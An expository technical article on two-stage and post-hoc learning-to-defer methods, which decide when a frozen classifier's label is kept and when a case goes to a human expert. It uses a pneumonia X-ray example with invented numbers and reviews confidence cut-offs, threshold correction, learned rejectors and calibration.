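# Two-stage and post-hoc training of deferral rules after a fixed classifier

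## The choice between a fixed classifier and a human expert

Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning in which a classifier answers some cases and a human expert answers the rest. A classifier is a model that predicts a label from an input, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" from a chest X-ray. A second function, the rejector, decides who answers each input. In joint training, developers fit the classifier and the rejector together by minimising a single loss. In two-stage training, they first fit the classifier or take an existing one, then freeze it and train the rejector. Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, call this staged learning and say that classifiers in existing deployments are typically trained without regard to the human.

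Research on deferral grew out of work on classifiers that may decline to answer, which goes back to a 1970 paper by Chow. In that setting, every declined case carries the same penalty. When declined cases go to an expert, the penalty varies from case to case because the expert is sometimes wrong too. Content moderation is a familiar example of deferring to an expert, in which an algorithm removes the posts that are easy to recognise and human moderators screen the others. The expert can also be a larger, slower model. The mathematics is the same, so several of the results below come from that setting.

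Suppose a hospital has a classifier that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays and has no plans to retrain it. For each new image, the hospital either accepts the classifier's label or has a radiologist read and label the image instead. One reason to divide the work this strictly is that people may rely too much on a model's prediction when they receive it as a second opinion. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, cite evidence that this happens when the model is wrong, and that such pairings rarely do better than the human or the model alone.

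To train a rejector, the hospital generally needs a sample of past images, each with its true label and a radiologist's label. The two labels can differ even when both come from people. In Mozannar and colleagues' version of the example, the true label can be the consensus of three or more radiologists, while the expert's prediction comes from a single radiologist outside that group. The radiologist may also have information that the software lacks, such as the patient's medical records, whereas the rejector's only input is the X-ray.

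### The deferral loss

Write x for the image, y for its true label, m for the radiologist's label and h(x) for the classifier's label. The rejector's decision is r(x), which equals 0 when the classifier keeps the case and 1 when the case goes to the radiologist. Each deferred case incurs a deferral cost c(x, y, m). The deferral loss is the average cost of the whole arrangement:

$$L(h, r) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbf{1}\{h(x) \neq y\}\cdot\mathbf{1}\{r(x)=0\} \;+\; c(x,y,m)\cdot\mathbf{1}\{r(x)=1\}\,\big]$$

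The symbol **1**{…} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, and 𝔼 is the average over the cases the hospital will see. Only one of the two terms applies to each case, so the loss doesn't count a mistake by the classifier on a deferred image, or a mistake the radiologist would have made on an image left to the classifier. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, formulate the problem with a loss of this form and allow general costs for both the classifier and the expert.

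If the deferral cost is the radiologist's error, c = **1**{m ≠ y}, the deferral loss is the error rate of the classifier and radiologist as one system. A hospital that also counts the radiologist's time can add a constant c₀ for each reading, so that c = c₀ + **1**{m ≠ y}. *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2022) concentrates on this form. The constant is in units of errors, so c₀ = 0.05 means that the hospital would accept up to twenty extra readings to avoid one wrong label. Dropping the radiologist's error leaves c = c₀, which is Chow's setting.

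### The best rule when the classifier cannot change

With h frozen, only the rejector is left to choose, and the problem becomes much easier than it looks, because the choice at one image has no effect on the loss at any other. Take a single image x. If the classifier keeps it, the expected loss is the probability that the classifier is wrong on such an image. If the radiologist takes it, the expected loss is the average deferral cost on such an image. The best rejector picks whichever is smaller, so it defers exactly when

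$$P\big(h(x) \neq y \mid x\big) \;>\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,c(x,y,m) \mid x\,\big].$$

If the loss from deferring is a fixed fee c₀ plus the radiologist's error, the rule defers an image when the classifier's chance of error exceeds the radiologist's by more than c₀. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) prove this rule in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* for two fixed models, with the second in the radiologist's place. Their proof doesn't restrict how either model was trained or how good it is. They also show that each image sent the wrong way increases the loss by the difference between the two sides of the inequality. An imperfect rejector therefore does little harm on images where the classifier and radiologist are about equally reliable, and most of its harm where one is far better than the other.

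The left-hand side of the inequality is the error of the hospital's actual classifier, which can differ from one minus the probability of the most probable label. The two are equal if the classifier always picks the most probable label. Such a classifier is Bayes-optimal, meaning that no function of the image could do better. Mozannar and Sontag derive their rule for this case, since they let the classifier vary along with the rejector, and so their condition compares the top label probability with the radiologist's accuracy. A frozen classifier may not be Bayes-optimal. Suppose that 70 per cent of patients with a certain kind of image have pneumonia, and the hospital's classifier labels such images "no pneumonia". One minus the top label probability is 0.3, but this classifier is wrong 70 per cent of the time. A radiologist who errs on 40 per cent of these images should get them, but a rule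 that used 0.3 would leave them with the classifier. Narasimhan and colleagues attach the same condition to their own result, noting that the two quantities agree when the first-stage model is Bayes-optimal. A model's confidence score is even less direct, because it is only an estimate of a probability.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A thousand X-rays fall into three groups, and the rejector can distinguish between groups but not between images in the same group.

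| Group | X-rays | Classifier's error rate | Radiologist's error rate | Classifier's errors | Radiologist's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 5% | 10% | 25 | 50 |
| B | 300 | 20% | 8% | 60 | 24 |
| C | 200 | 40% | 45% | 80 | 90 |
| All | 1,000 | 16.5% | 16.4% | 165 | 164 |

Working alone, the classifier makes 165 errors and the radiologist makes 164, but their error rates differ by group. With no fee for deferring, the rule defers to the radiologist wherever the classifier's error rate is higher, which is only in group B. The system then makes 25 errors on A, 24 on B and 80 on C, for a total of 129, and the radiologist reads 300 images instead of 1,000.

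The classifier does worst on the images in group C, but they should not go to the radiologist, who does even worse on them. Deferring all 200 would add ten errors. Images that are hard for the classifier are good candidates for deferral only if the expert is more accurate on them.

A rejector that uses only the group can do no better than 129. More detailed information about individual images could lower that figure. If the classifier and the expert err independently within each group, both are wrong on about 43 of the thousand images, and no rule for choosing between their answers could make fewer errors. But reaching 43 would require knowing in advance which of them is right about each patient. Jitkrittum and colleagues define an ideal rule of this kind and use it only as a benchmark, because it depends on the true label.

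*The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar pattern in real data from retinal photographs, with error rates of roughly 5.5 per cent for doctors, 4 per cent for an algorithm that handles every image, and 3.5 per cent for the best division of images between them. Part of that last gain came from giving the doctors' share of the images to more than one doctor, so it does not isolate the effect of choosing between classifier and expert.

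### When the experts have limited time

A hospital may not know what an hour of a radiologist's time is worth in misdiagnoses, but it usually knows how many hours it has. It can then ask for the rejector with the lowest loss among those that defer at most a fraction b of all images. Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, solve this for any fixed model. Let d(x) be the classifier's expected loss on x minus the radiologist's. Deferring x lowers the total loss by d(x), so the hospital should spend its readings where d(x) is largest. Their Theorem 3 accordingly defers when

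$$d(x) > t,$$

where the threshold t is the value of τ ≥ 0 that minimises the average of τb + max(d(x) − τ, 0). The threshold never falls below zero. If the hospital in the example could have 600 images read, the rule would still send only the 300 in group B, because on every other image a reading makes matters worse.

This threshold is equivalent to a fixed penalty for each deferral. To prove the theorem, Okati and colleagues add a penalty τ (a Lagrange multiplier) to each deferral and adjust it until the number of deferrals fits the workload limit. The rejector then compares the classifier's loss with the radiologist's loss plus τ, which is the earlier rule with c₀ = τ. Jitkrittum and colleagues show more generally that, under mild assumptions about the distribution of cases, every limit on the deferral rate has a corresponding penalty that leads to the same rule. A hospital can therefore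 set a limit and find the penalty it implies. A threshold of 0.12 would mean that one more reading by the radiologist prevents about an eighth of an error.

The mild assumptions matter when many cases share the same value of d(x). Suppose the radiologists can read only 150 of the thousand X-rays, so b = 0.15. The difference d(x) is 0.20 − 0.08 = 0.12 in group B and negative in the other groups, so the formula gives t = 0.12. But no image has a difference strictly above 0.12, so the rule defers nothing and the hospital still makes 165 errors. Lowering the threshold slightly defers all 300 images in group B, which exceeds the limit. No fixed fee solves this by itself. The sensible course is to defer a random half of group B, which saves 18 errors and leaves 147.

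Charusaie and Samadi (2024), in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*, show that finding the best rule under a workload limit is NP-hard if the rejector may not randomise and there are finitely many kinds of case. This means that no known method solves every instance efficiently. The task includes, as a special case, the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag of limited capacity. Each kind of case is an item, its weight is the number of expert readings it takes up, and its value is the number of errors saved. Their theorem concerns choosing the classifier and the rejector together, but the packing problem arises from the deferral decisions, so it remains when the classifier is fixed. Randomising at the threshold removes it. If the rejector gives nearly every image its own score, ties are rare and a plain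 threshold is good enough. With or without randomising, the limit holds on average over many cases, and the workload on a single busy day can still exceed it.

### Learning a rule from data

The hospital does not know the probabilities in any of these formulas. It has only a finite sample of images with labels. Searching for the functions that give the lowest deferral loss on that sample is hard because the loss counts mistakes. A slight change to a parameter of the rejector usually changes no decision and leaves the loss the same, but when a decision does flip, the loss jumps. Gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, therefore has no slope to follow. Methods that don't need a slope do not solve the problem in general either. Mozannar and colleagues prove that even when some linear classifier and linear rejector together make no errors, no efficient algorithm is sure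 to find a pair with an error rate appreciably below one half, unless two complexity classes that most researchers believe to be different (NP and RP) are the same.

Practitioners therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth function that stands in for the deferral loss and is large when the decisions are bad. Ordinary classification also uses surrogates. For example, a network trained to recognise pneumonia minimises cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the true label, although its users care about the number of wrong labels. Many surrogates are also convex in the model's scores, so any local minimum with respect to those scores is a global minimum. *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) stresses that, for classification in general, convexity makes the computation efficient but leaves open what a low surrogate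 loss implies about the loss that matters.

Bayes-consistency is the usual minimum requirement for a surrogate loss. A surrogate is Bayes-consistent if driving it towards its lowest possible value over all functions also drives the deferral loss towards its lowest possible value. Without this property, more data and a bigger network could bring the learner closer to the wrong rule. Even with it, a gap remains between theory and practice, because a learner can only choose from a limited set of functions, called the hypothesis class, such as linear functions or one network architecture. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that Bayes-consistency does not account for the hypothesis class; stronger forms of consistency do.

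Mozannar and Sontag used these ideas to build the method of joint training on which much later work rests. They take a network with one output per label and add one more output, "defer". The softmax function turns all the outputs into positive numbers that sum to one. At test time the largest output wins, and if it is "defer" the case goes to the expert. For a training image with true label y, the surrogate loss is

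$$-\log p_y(x) \;-\; \mathbf{1}\{m = y\}\,\log p_{\text{defer}}(x).$$

On images that the radiologist got wrong, only the first term is present and the network trains as an ordinary classifier. On images that the radiologist got right, the loss rewards both the true label and "defer", although all the outputs must sum to one. At the optimum, each label's output equals its true probability divided by 1 + a, where a is the radiologist's chance of being right on that image, and the "defer" output equals a divided by 1 + a. For example, if an image has an 80 per cent probability of pneumonia and the radiologist is right on 92 per cent of such images, the outputs are about 0.42 for pneumonia, 0.10 for no pneumonia and 0.48 for "defer". The case therefore goes to the radiologist, who is more likely to be right than the classifier. Dividing the label probabilities and a by the same number preserves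 their order, which is why the loss is Bayes-consistent.

Because all the outputs share one network, the radiologist's record also affects how the classifier trains. The classifier can become less accurate on images the radiologist handles well and use its capacity for the others. A frozen classifier cannot adapt this way, which can reduce accuracy. However, *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) examines five losses that treat experts as extra outputs beside the labels, and attributes distorted probabilities and interference between the classifier and experts to that design. The paper's alternative loss gives the classifier and each expert separate outputs. If these outputs come from separate networks, the same loss can also be used for two-stage training.

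Freezing the classifier simplifies the learning problem to one yes-or-no decision per image, with the loss from either choice known on the training sample. If deferring carries no fee, the decision does not change the loss on images that the classifier and radiologist both get right or both get wrong, so the rejector has to learn from the images on which exactly one of them erred.

### Three things called "post-hoc"

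In papers and products, "post-hoc deferral" refers to quite different procedures, but all of them add something on top of an already trained model.

The simplest version keeps the classifier's confidence scores as they are and sends images that score below a cut-off, say 0.8, to a radiologist. The hospital can set this rule up without any radiologists' predictions, so the rule cannot account for where radiologists are weak. In the example, even perfectly accurate confidence scores would defer group C first, then B, then A, so no cut-off defers B alone. Deferring only C gives 175 errors, which is worse than deferring nothing. The best cut-off defers both C and B, giving 139 errors with 500 readings, compared with 129 errors and 300 readings under the optimal rule. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that a confidence threshold does as well as the optimal rule when ranking cases by the first model's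 chance of being right gives the same order as ranking them by its advantage over the second. An expert who is equally accurate on every case satisfies this condition.

In another procedure, the hospital fits a second model that predicts, from the image, how likely the radiologist is to be wrong, and compares this prediction with the classifier's own estimated error. Raghu and colleagues rank images by the difference between the two estimates, which they call a triage score. Despite its name, the threshold correction of Narasimhan and colleagues is also a procedure of this kind, because it needs an estimate of the expert's error as well as the label probabilities. The threshold comes in when the hospital adds a fee c₀, which it can later change without retraining.

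Finally, one can train a rejector directly. The hospital runs the frozen classifier on the training images, notes where it and the radiologist each went wrong, and fits a function that decides when to defer. Narasimhan and colleagues do this by minimising a surrogate loss over the rejector alone. Jitkrittum and colleagues have a variant that uses regression. For each image, the target is +1 if only the second decision-maker was right, −1 if only the first was right, and 0 otherwise, and the rule defers wherever the predicted value exceeds the fee. On the thousand X-rays, these targets average −0.05 in groups A and C and +0.12 in group B, so a regression that recovers these averages sends group B to the radiologist at any fee below 0.12.

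## Comparing the model's confidence with the expert's predicted accuracy

An early two-stage method estimates the classifier's and the radiologist's chances of error on each image, then applies the optimal rule by sending the image to whichever has the lower estimated error. The hospital first trains a classifier on labelled images in the usual way. It then takes images that a radiologist has also read, marks each reading as right or wrong, and trains a second model to predict from the image whether the radiologist will be wrong. The classifier's estimated chance of error can simply be one minus its confidence.

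### Triage of retinal photographs

Raghu and colleagues tried this on photographs of the retina, which doctors grade from 1 to 5 for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by high blood sugar. A patient with grade 3 or above needs a specialist immediately. The classifier is a neural network that outputs a probability for each grade. The probabilities for grades 3 to 5 add up to m(x), the estimated probability that the patient needs a referral. The classifier refers every patient whose m(x) is above a cut-off, which the researchers chose so that the classifier would refer as many patients as the doctors did.

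Two small additional networks predict errors from the classifier's internal representation of the image. One predicts whether the classifier's decision will differ from the doctors' grades. The other is meant to predict the doctors' mistakes, but most training images had only one to three grades and no verified diagnosis, so Raghu and colleagues trained it to predict disagreement between doctors instead. For each image with at least two grades, they split the grades into two halves and trained the network to predict whether the halves would lead to different referral decisions.

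Disagreement between doctors is a usable substitute for their error rate, but the two rates are not equal. If two doctors each err independently on 10 per cent of a certain kind of image, they disagree on 18 per cent. A rule that treated 18 per cent as the doctors' error rate would leave these images to a classifier that errs on 15 per cent, although a single doctor would err on only 10 per cent. When doctors tend to make the same mistake, disagreement instead understates their error rate, because they agree on wrong answers.

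The test set was small, but each image had many individual grades and a final diagnosis that several doctors had settled by discussion. Raghu and colleagues ranked the images by predicted doctor error minus predicted classifier error, assigned the highest-ranked images to the classifier, and divided a fixed number of doctors' grades among the rest. The best split produced the 3.5 per cent error rate mentioned earlier. Doctors had a lower chance of error than the classifier on only about 5 per cent of the images, so replacing the classifier with one doctor would help on few of them. Ranking by the true difference in error, which requires the final diagnosis, did much better than ranking by the predicted difference, so better error predictors could still improve the result considerably.

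The ranking is also useful to a hospital that considers a mistake by software worse than the same mistake by a doctor. The classifier made no errors in the top 44 per cent of images in the ranking, so the hospital could automate those however heavily it weighted the classifier's mistakes. The classifier might still make errors in this group with new patients, because the researchers set the group's size by looking at where the errors began, and the test set was small.

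Raghu and colleagues also tried a simpler score, m(x)(1 − m(x)), which is largest when m(x) is one half and requires no extra training. Sending the images with the highest scores to doctors still beat both the classifier alone and the doctors alone, though by less than the two error predictors did, and the error-free group shrank to 35 per cent. On a second set of images with noisier labels, the simple score was slightly better at finding error-free images. In one of three training runs on that set, the error predictors placed two of the classifier's mistakes near the top of the ranking. Modelling the doctors separately seems to help on this task, but not by enough, or reliably enough, to make the simple score pointless.

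### Predicting disagreement among doctors

The network that predicts doctors' disagreement comes from an earlier paper by the same group, *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions* (2018). Raghu, Blumer and colleagues wanted to find patients who would benefit from a second doctor's opinion. One way is to train a classifier on the distribution of doctors' grades and use its output to calculate the probability that two doctors disagree, which is 1 − Σp_l², where p_l is the probability the classifier gives grade l. The other way is to train a model on the disagreement itself.

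The paper proves that estimating disagreement from the classifier's output gives a biased answer when doctors have information that the model lacks. Suppose an X-ray is equally likely to come from two types of patient, and the medical records show which. Radiologists who see the records all say "pneumonia" for one type and "no pneumonia" for the other, so they never disagree about the same patient. A classifier given only the image correctly assigns each label a probability of one half, and the formula turns this into a 50 per cent chance of disagreement. A model trained on observed disagreements would learn that the chance is zero. The bias arises because the formula is concave, so applying it to an average of several distributions gives a value at least as high as the average of its values for each distribution.

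The same example shows why a classifier's uncertainty is weak evidence of the expert's. The classifier errs on half of these patients, so if the radiologists diagnose all of them correctly, the images are ideal for deferral. A hospital that assumed its radiologists also found these images difficult would miss the opportunity to defer them.

On the retinal photographs, direct prediction had a modest advantage over the ordinary classifier. Raghu and colleagues report the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a randomly chosen high-disagreement image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen low-disagreement one. Direct prediction reached 78.1 per cent and the ordinary classifier 73.4 per cent. Retraining the classifier's last layers on images with several grades and recalibrating it raised its result to 76.6 per cent, which closed most of the gap. The direct models also did better on the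 images with a final diagnosis, where the task was to predict whether most of the individual doctors had got it wrong (81.0 per cent against 79.0 for the best classifier-based score). When the researchers ranked those images by difficulty, the direct models' ranking was about as accurate as one based on five doctors' grades, and the classifiers' ranking was about as accurate as one based on four.

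### Chow's rule and the constant expert

Many systems skip the model of the expert and defer whenever the classifier's confidence is low. The justification is Chow's rule, which declines to answer when

$$1 - \max_y P(y \mid x) > c_0.$$

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out the rule for two labels. With a penalty of 0.2 for declining, the rule predicts "pneumonia" when the probability of pneumonia is above 0.8, predicts "no pneumonia" when it is below 0.2, and declines in between.

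Chow's rule has no term for the expert's mistakes, but it is still the best rule for a Bayes-optimal classifier if the expert is equally accurate on every image. If a radiologist errs on 8 per cent of images of every kind and each reading adds a loss of 0.05, deferring has an expected loss of 0.13 on every image, and the hospital should defer whenever the classifier's confidence is below 0.87. A different error rate would move this cut-off without changing the order in which images go to the radiologist, so a hospital that chooses the cut-off to match the number of readings it can afford does not need to know the error rate.

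The assumption fails in the running example of a thousand X-rays, where the radiologist does worst on group C. If the radiologist has time for 200 readings, a confidence cut-off uses all of them on group C, and the system makes 175 errors. Deferring any 200 images from group B instead results in 141 errors, 34 fewer for the same workload.

Chow's rule also assumes that the probabilities are known, but they only need to be accurate enough to fall on the correct side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out that with a penalty of 0.2 it makes no difference whether the probability of pneumonia is 0.88 or 0.96, since both are above the threshold of 0.8. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) is therefore stricter than necessary in saying that the rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which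 are impossible to obtain in practice. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and others, who found that Chow's rule performed poorly when the errors in the probabilities were large and proposed a separate threshold for each class. Comparing the classifier with an expert whose accuracy varies requires the classifier's probabilities to be accurate over a wider range, because the cut-off changes from image to image.

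### Where confidence fails and what learned rules add

Jitkrittum and colleagues give a ranking condition under which a confidence cut-off is good enough for deferring from one fixed model to another. This condition tends to fail in three situations.

A confidence cut-off can fail when the expert is a specialist, excellent on some inputs and poor on the rest. The classifier's low-confidence images include many outside the expert's specialty, and deferring those lowers accuracy, as in group C. The cut-off can also fail when labels are noisy. If the recorded labels for some kinds of image are close to random, both models are right only at chance level. The classifier's confidence on these images is low, so the cut-off sends them to the expert, whose answer is no better. A third situation is distribution shift, where the cases in use differ from those in training. Confidence scores that were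 reasonable on the training data can then be misleading, and the shift may affect the two models differently.

To avoid these failures, Jitkrittum and colleagues trained a small network to decide when to defer. They tried three training targets:

- **Diff-01** is the target of +1, −1 or 0 described earlier, which records whether only one of the two was right.
- **Diff-Prob** is the probability that the expert model gave to the true label, minus the probability that the classifier gave to it.
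- **MaxProb** is the expert model's highest probability for any label. The rule subtracts the classifier's own confidence from the prediction and defers if the difference exceeds the fee.

Of these, only Diff-01 applies directly to a radiologist who gives a label without probabilities. MaxProb can also fail when the expert is a specialist. Jitkrittum and colleagues trained a model only on dog pictures and found that it could be highly confident about pictures of other things. A deferral rule based on this confidence would send the model the wrong images, so they recommend considering the probability the expert model gives to the true label.

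The network that decides whether to defer is small, with hidden layers of 64 and 16 units, and trains in a few minutes. Its inputs are the classifier's predicted label, its ten highest probabilities and the entropy of its output (a measure of how spread out the probabilities are). The network doesn't receive the image itself, but these inputs are enough for it to learn, for example, that it is better to defer when the classifier predicts a breed of dog.

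The specialist experiment used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, of which 119 are dogs. The classifier trained on every category, while the larger expert model trained on all the dog pictures and a varying share of the others. When the expert trained on all the images, the learned rules did little better than the confidence cut-off. Their advantage grew as the share of non-dog pictures fell to a few per cent, especially when the system could defer only a small fraction of images.

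To test label noise, the researchers randomised the training labels in 10 or 25 of the classes in CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. The learned rules were more accurate than confidence over a wide range of deferral rates, because they learned not to defer images that neither model could label reliably. Diff-01 also did clearly better than confidence on a version of ImageNet with naturally occurring label errors. To test distribution shift, the researchers trained the models on CIFAR-100 data in which 50 or 75 classes had a tenth as many images as the others, then tested them on equal numbers of images from every class. Diff-01 again showed the clearest gains, because it learned to defer images from the rare classes, which the larger model was better at labelling. Without noise or shift, the learned rules had little or no advantage over confidence in either experiment.

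There are also cases where a learned rule probably brings no gain. If the expert model's probabilities are exactly right, predicting its confidence means estimating the true label probabilities, which the classifier was already trained to do. A learned rule is unlikely to do this better without new information. If the expert's mistakes can't be predicted from the available inputs, the best prediction of its error is its average error. That number is the same for every image, so the rule reduces to a confidence cut-off. A hospital could therefore gain nothing from modelling its radiologists, even if they vary a great deal from image to image.

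The learned rule has to be estimated from a limited sample, and Jitkrittum and colleagues bound the damage this can do. Let g\*(x) be the expert's true advantage in accuracy on image x, and let ĝ(x) be the learned estimate. The deferral loss exceeds that of the optimal rule by at most

$$2\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat g(x)-g^*(x))^2\big]}.$$

In the guarantee for Diff-01, the quantity under the square root has two parts. The first is the error of the best function in the hypothesis class, which more data cannot reduce. For example, if a dog and a cat produce the same classifier outputs, a network with only those outputs as input has to treat them alike. The second part comes from the finite sample and shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. Because of the outer square root, halving this part's contribution to the guarantee requires sixteen times as many examples.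 Actual performance may improve faster than the guarantee.

Overfitting was a problem in the experiments. When the dog specialist had trained on 8 per cent of the non-dog pictures, its advantage was harder to predict. Diff-01 then did well on its training images but did not generalise to new ones, even though the network was small.

*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern when it tested several rules on CIFAR-100 and on small medical images, with neural networks as the experts. All the methods performed similarly on clean data. With a specialist expert on skin lesion images, the confidence cut-off did extremely badly, while Diff-01 did well on average but varied a lot between runs. With a specialist on tissue sample images, Diff-01 failed badly, possibly because of overfitting, according to the paper.

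Soen and colleagues weight each training image twice, once by how well the classifier did on it and once by how well the expert did, and train a function to tell the two weightings apart. The system defers where the expert's weighting dominates. The method ranked first or second in the settings with corrupted data, though one of its two versions also lost accuracy on the tissue images. These results suggest checking any learned rule against the plain confidence cut-off on held-out cases before using it.

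### Threshold correction

Narasimhan and colleagues developed the comparison into a method that works for any fee. It needs an estimate π_y(x) of the probability of each label y and an estimate ε(x) of the expert's chance of error. The system defers when

$$1 - \max_y \pi_y(x) \;\geq\; \varepsilon(x) + c_0.$$

The fee c₀ appears only in this last step. If an X-ray has an estimated 80 per cent probability of pneumonia and the radiologist's estimated error is 8 per cent, the hospital defers it at any fee up to 0.12. With a joint loss that includes the fee, the hospital would have to retrain for each new fee. Narasimhan and colleagues also found that models trained with such losses fit the training data poorly when the fee was above zero.

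They obtain both estimates from one network. It has an output for each label and a further output s(x) for the expert, and it minimises the following loss, in which the fee is zero:

$$-\log p_y(x) \;+\; \mathbf{1}\{m=y\}\log\!\big(1+e^{-s(x)}\big) \;+\; \mathbf{1}\{m\neq y\}\log\!\big(1+e^{s(x)}\big).$$

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy for the labels, with probabilities from a softmax over the label outputs alone. The other two terms are a logistic regression on whether the radiologist was right. They push s(x) up on images where the radiologist gave the true label and down on the others, so that 1/(1 + e^(−s(x))) estimates the radiologist's accuracy, and ε(x) is one minus this value. The main text of *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* mistakenly sets ε(x) equal to the estimated accuracy, but the deferral rule in its supplementary material uses ε(x) correctly.

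This loss combines two existing approaches. Mozannar and Sontag's joint loss puts the labels and "defer" into a single softmax, which Verma and Nalisnick (2022) showed can give poorly calibrated estimates of the expert's error. Verma and Nalisnick instead proposed a one-versus-all loss, which treats every output as a separate yes-or-no question. This works well for the expert's output, but the label probabilities no longer have to sum to one, so with many labels several can be high at once. Narasimhan and colleagues therefore keep the softmax for the labels and use the one-versus-all loss only for the expert. On CIFAR-100, this combination gave more accurate label probabilities than one-versus-all alone.

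All the outputs are computed from the same internal representation of the image, so the radiologist's record influences the classifier during training. Only the fee is added after training. A hospital would have to retrain its existing classifier to use this loss, but it could still use the threshold rule by taking π from the frozen classifier and training a separate model for ε, much as Raghu and colleagues did. The supplementary material includes such a version, and at least one of the methods with a shared network did better than it at almost every deferral rate on two image datasets.

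Narasimhan and colleagues also prove how much the system can lose if the estimates are wrong. Write η_y(x) for the true label probabilities and e(x) for the expert's true chance of error. Compared with the best possible classifier and rejector, the excess deferral loss is at most

$$(1+c_0)\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_y |\eta_y(x)-\pi_y(x)|\Big] \;+\; 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,|e(x)-\varepsilon(x)|\,\big].$$

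If both estimates approach the truth, the system approaches the best possible one for any fee. The bound does not depend on how the hospital obtained the estimates, so it also covers two separately trained models. But its first term includes the error in the classifier's probabilities, so if a frozen classifier's probabilities are far from the true ones, even a perfect model of the radiologist does not reduce that term.

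The bound is too loose to predict actual error rates. Suppose there are two labels, each label probability is off by 0.05, the expert's error is off by 0.03, and the fee is 0.05. The bound then allows an excess loss of 1.05 × 0.10 + 2 × 0.03 = 0.165, which happens to equal the classifier's error rate in the running example. The actual excess loss would be much smaller. If the predicted label is the right one, errors of this size can change a deferral decision only when the two sides of the true comparison are within 0.08 of each other, and a wrong decision on such an image adds at most 0.08 to the expected loss.

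### What an overconfident classifier does to the comparison

The rule treats the classifier's confidence as a probability, which is justified only if the classifier is calibrated. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) defines a calibrated classifier as one whose predictions with confidence p are correct with probability p. Neural networks are often miscalibrated. Suppose the classifier in the running example is overconfident, while the hospital knows the radiologist's error rates exactly and charges no fee.

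| Group | Reported confidence | Error this implies | Actual error | Radiologist's error | Decision as reported | Decision after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 1% | 5% | 10% | keep | keep |
| B | 0.95 | 5% | 20% | 8% | keep | defer |
| C | 0.85 | 15% | 40% | 45% | keep | keep |

Judged by its reported confidence, the classifier appears to beat the radiologist in every group, so the rule defers nothing and the system makes 165 errors, the same as without a radiologist. To recalibrate the scores, the hospital would check them against the true labels of images not used in training. It would find that predictions with a confidence of 0.95 are right only 80 per cent of the time and replace 0.95 with 0.80. The rule would then defer group B, and the total would fall to the optimal 129 errors.

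Standard ways to recalibrate include histogram binning, which sorts held-out images into bins by confidence and replaces each score with the accuracy in its bin. Platt scaling fits a smooth S-shaped curve from scores to probabilities, and isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. All three need true labels but no readings by the radiologist, so a hospital can recalibrate its classifier on ordinary labelled images. The estimate of the radiologist's error can also be miscalibrated, and correcting it requires the radiologist's readings.

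Overconfidence does much less harm when the deferral rule is a plain confidence cut-off. The inflated scores in the table still put group C lowest, then B, then A, so a hospital that defers a fixed share of its images would pick the same ones before and after recalibration. Overconfidence affects the comparison with the radiologist more because that comparison puts the classifier's score and the radiologist's error rate on one scale. Raghu and colleagues had this problem when they measured how often their classifier and the doctors erred on each image, because the classifier's raw outputs were poorly calibrated and on a different scale from the doctors' error rates. They therefore drew one doctor's grade at random for each image, counted the referrals, and had the classifier refer the same number of patients from the top of its own ranking. They repeated this 2,000 times and used the share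 of rounds in which the classifier referred a patient as its probability of referral.

Adjusting the threshold on past cases can also make up for some miscalibration. In the table, subtracting 0.05 from the radiologist's error rate in every comparison would defer only group B. This works because one correction happens to suit all three groups. If the classifier were overconfident on some images and underconfident on others, a single adjustment could correct the decision for one group and make it wrong for another.

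Even perfect calibration does not guarantee good decisions, because it concerns the average over all images with the same score. Suppose the classifier reports a confidence of 0.85 for every image in groups A and C, and 0.80 for group B. It is right on 595 of the 700 images in A and C together, which is 85 per cent, so its scores are calibrated. But the classifier errs on only 5 per cent of group A, while the rule uses the 15 per cent error rate implied by the score. The rule therefore sends all 500 images in group A to a radiologist who errs on 10 per cent of them. Group B also goes to the radiologist, and the system makes 154 errors with 800 readings. If the classifier kept group A, the system would make 129 errors with 300 readings. Recalibration cannot fix this, because it gives images with equal scores equal probabilities. The hospital would need a model that predicts the classifier's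 errors from the image and can tell group A from group C.

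## Training only the rejector on top of a frozen model

Threshold correction needs good estimates of how likely the frozen classifier and the radiologist each are to be wrong, although the hospital only has to know which is less likely to be wrong. Narasimhan and colleagues suggest that predicting this may be simpler, and their second post-hoc method learns to do so directly from the recorded mistakes of both.

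### The rejector loss

The rejector gives each image a score v(x) and defers when the score is positive. Its loss on one training image is

$$\mathbf{1}\{h(x)\neq y\}\;\phi\big(v(x)\big) \;+\; c(x,y,m)\;\phi\big(-v(x)\big), \qquad \phi(z)=\log(1+e^{-z}).$$

The value φ(v) is large when v is far below zero, where the rejector firmly keeps the image, and φ(−v) is large when v is far above zero, where it firmly defers. The first term is the classifier's error times a penalty for keeping the image, and the second is the deferral cost times a penalty for deferring it. The deferral loss has the same two terms, but with step functions in place of the surrogate's smooth penalties.

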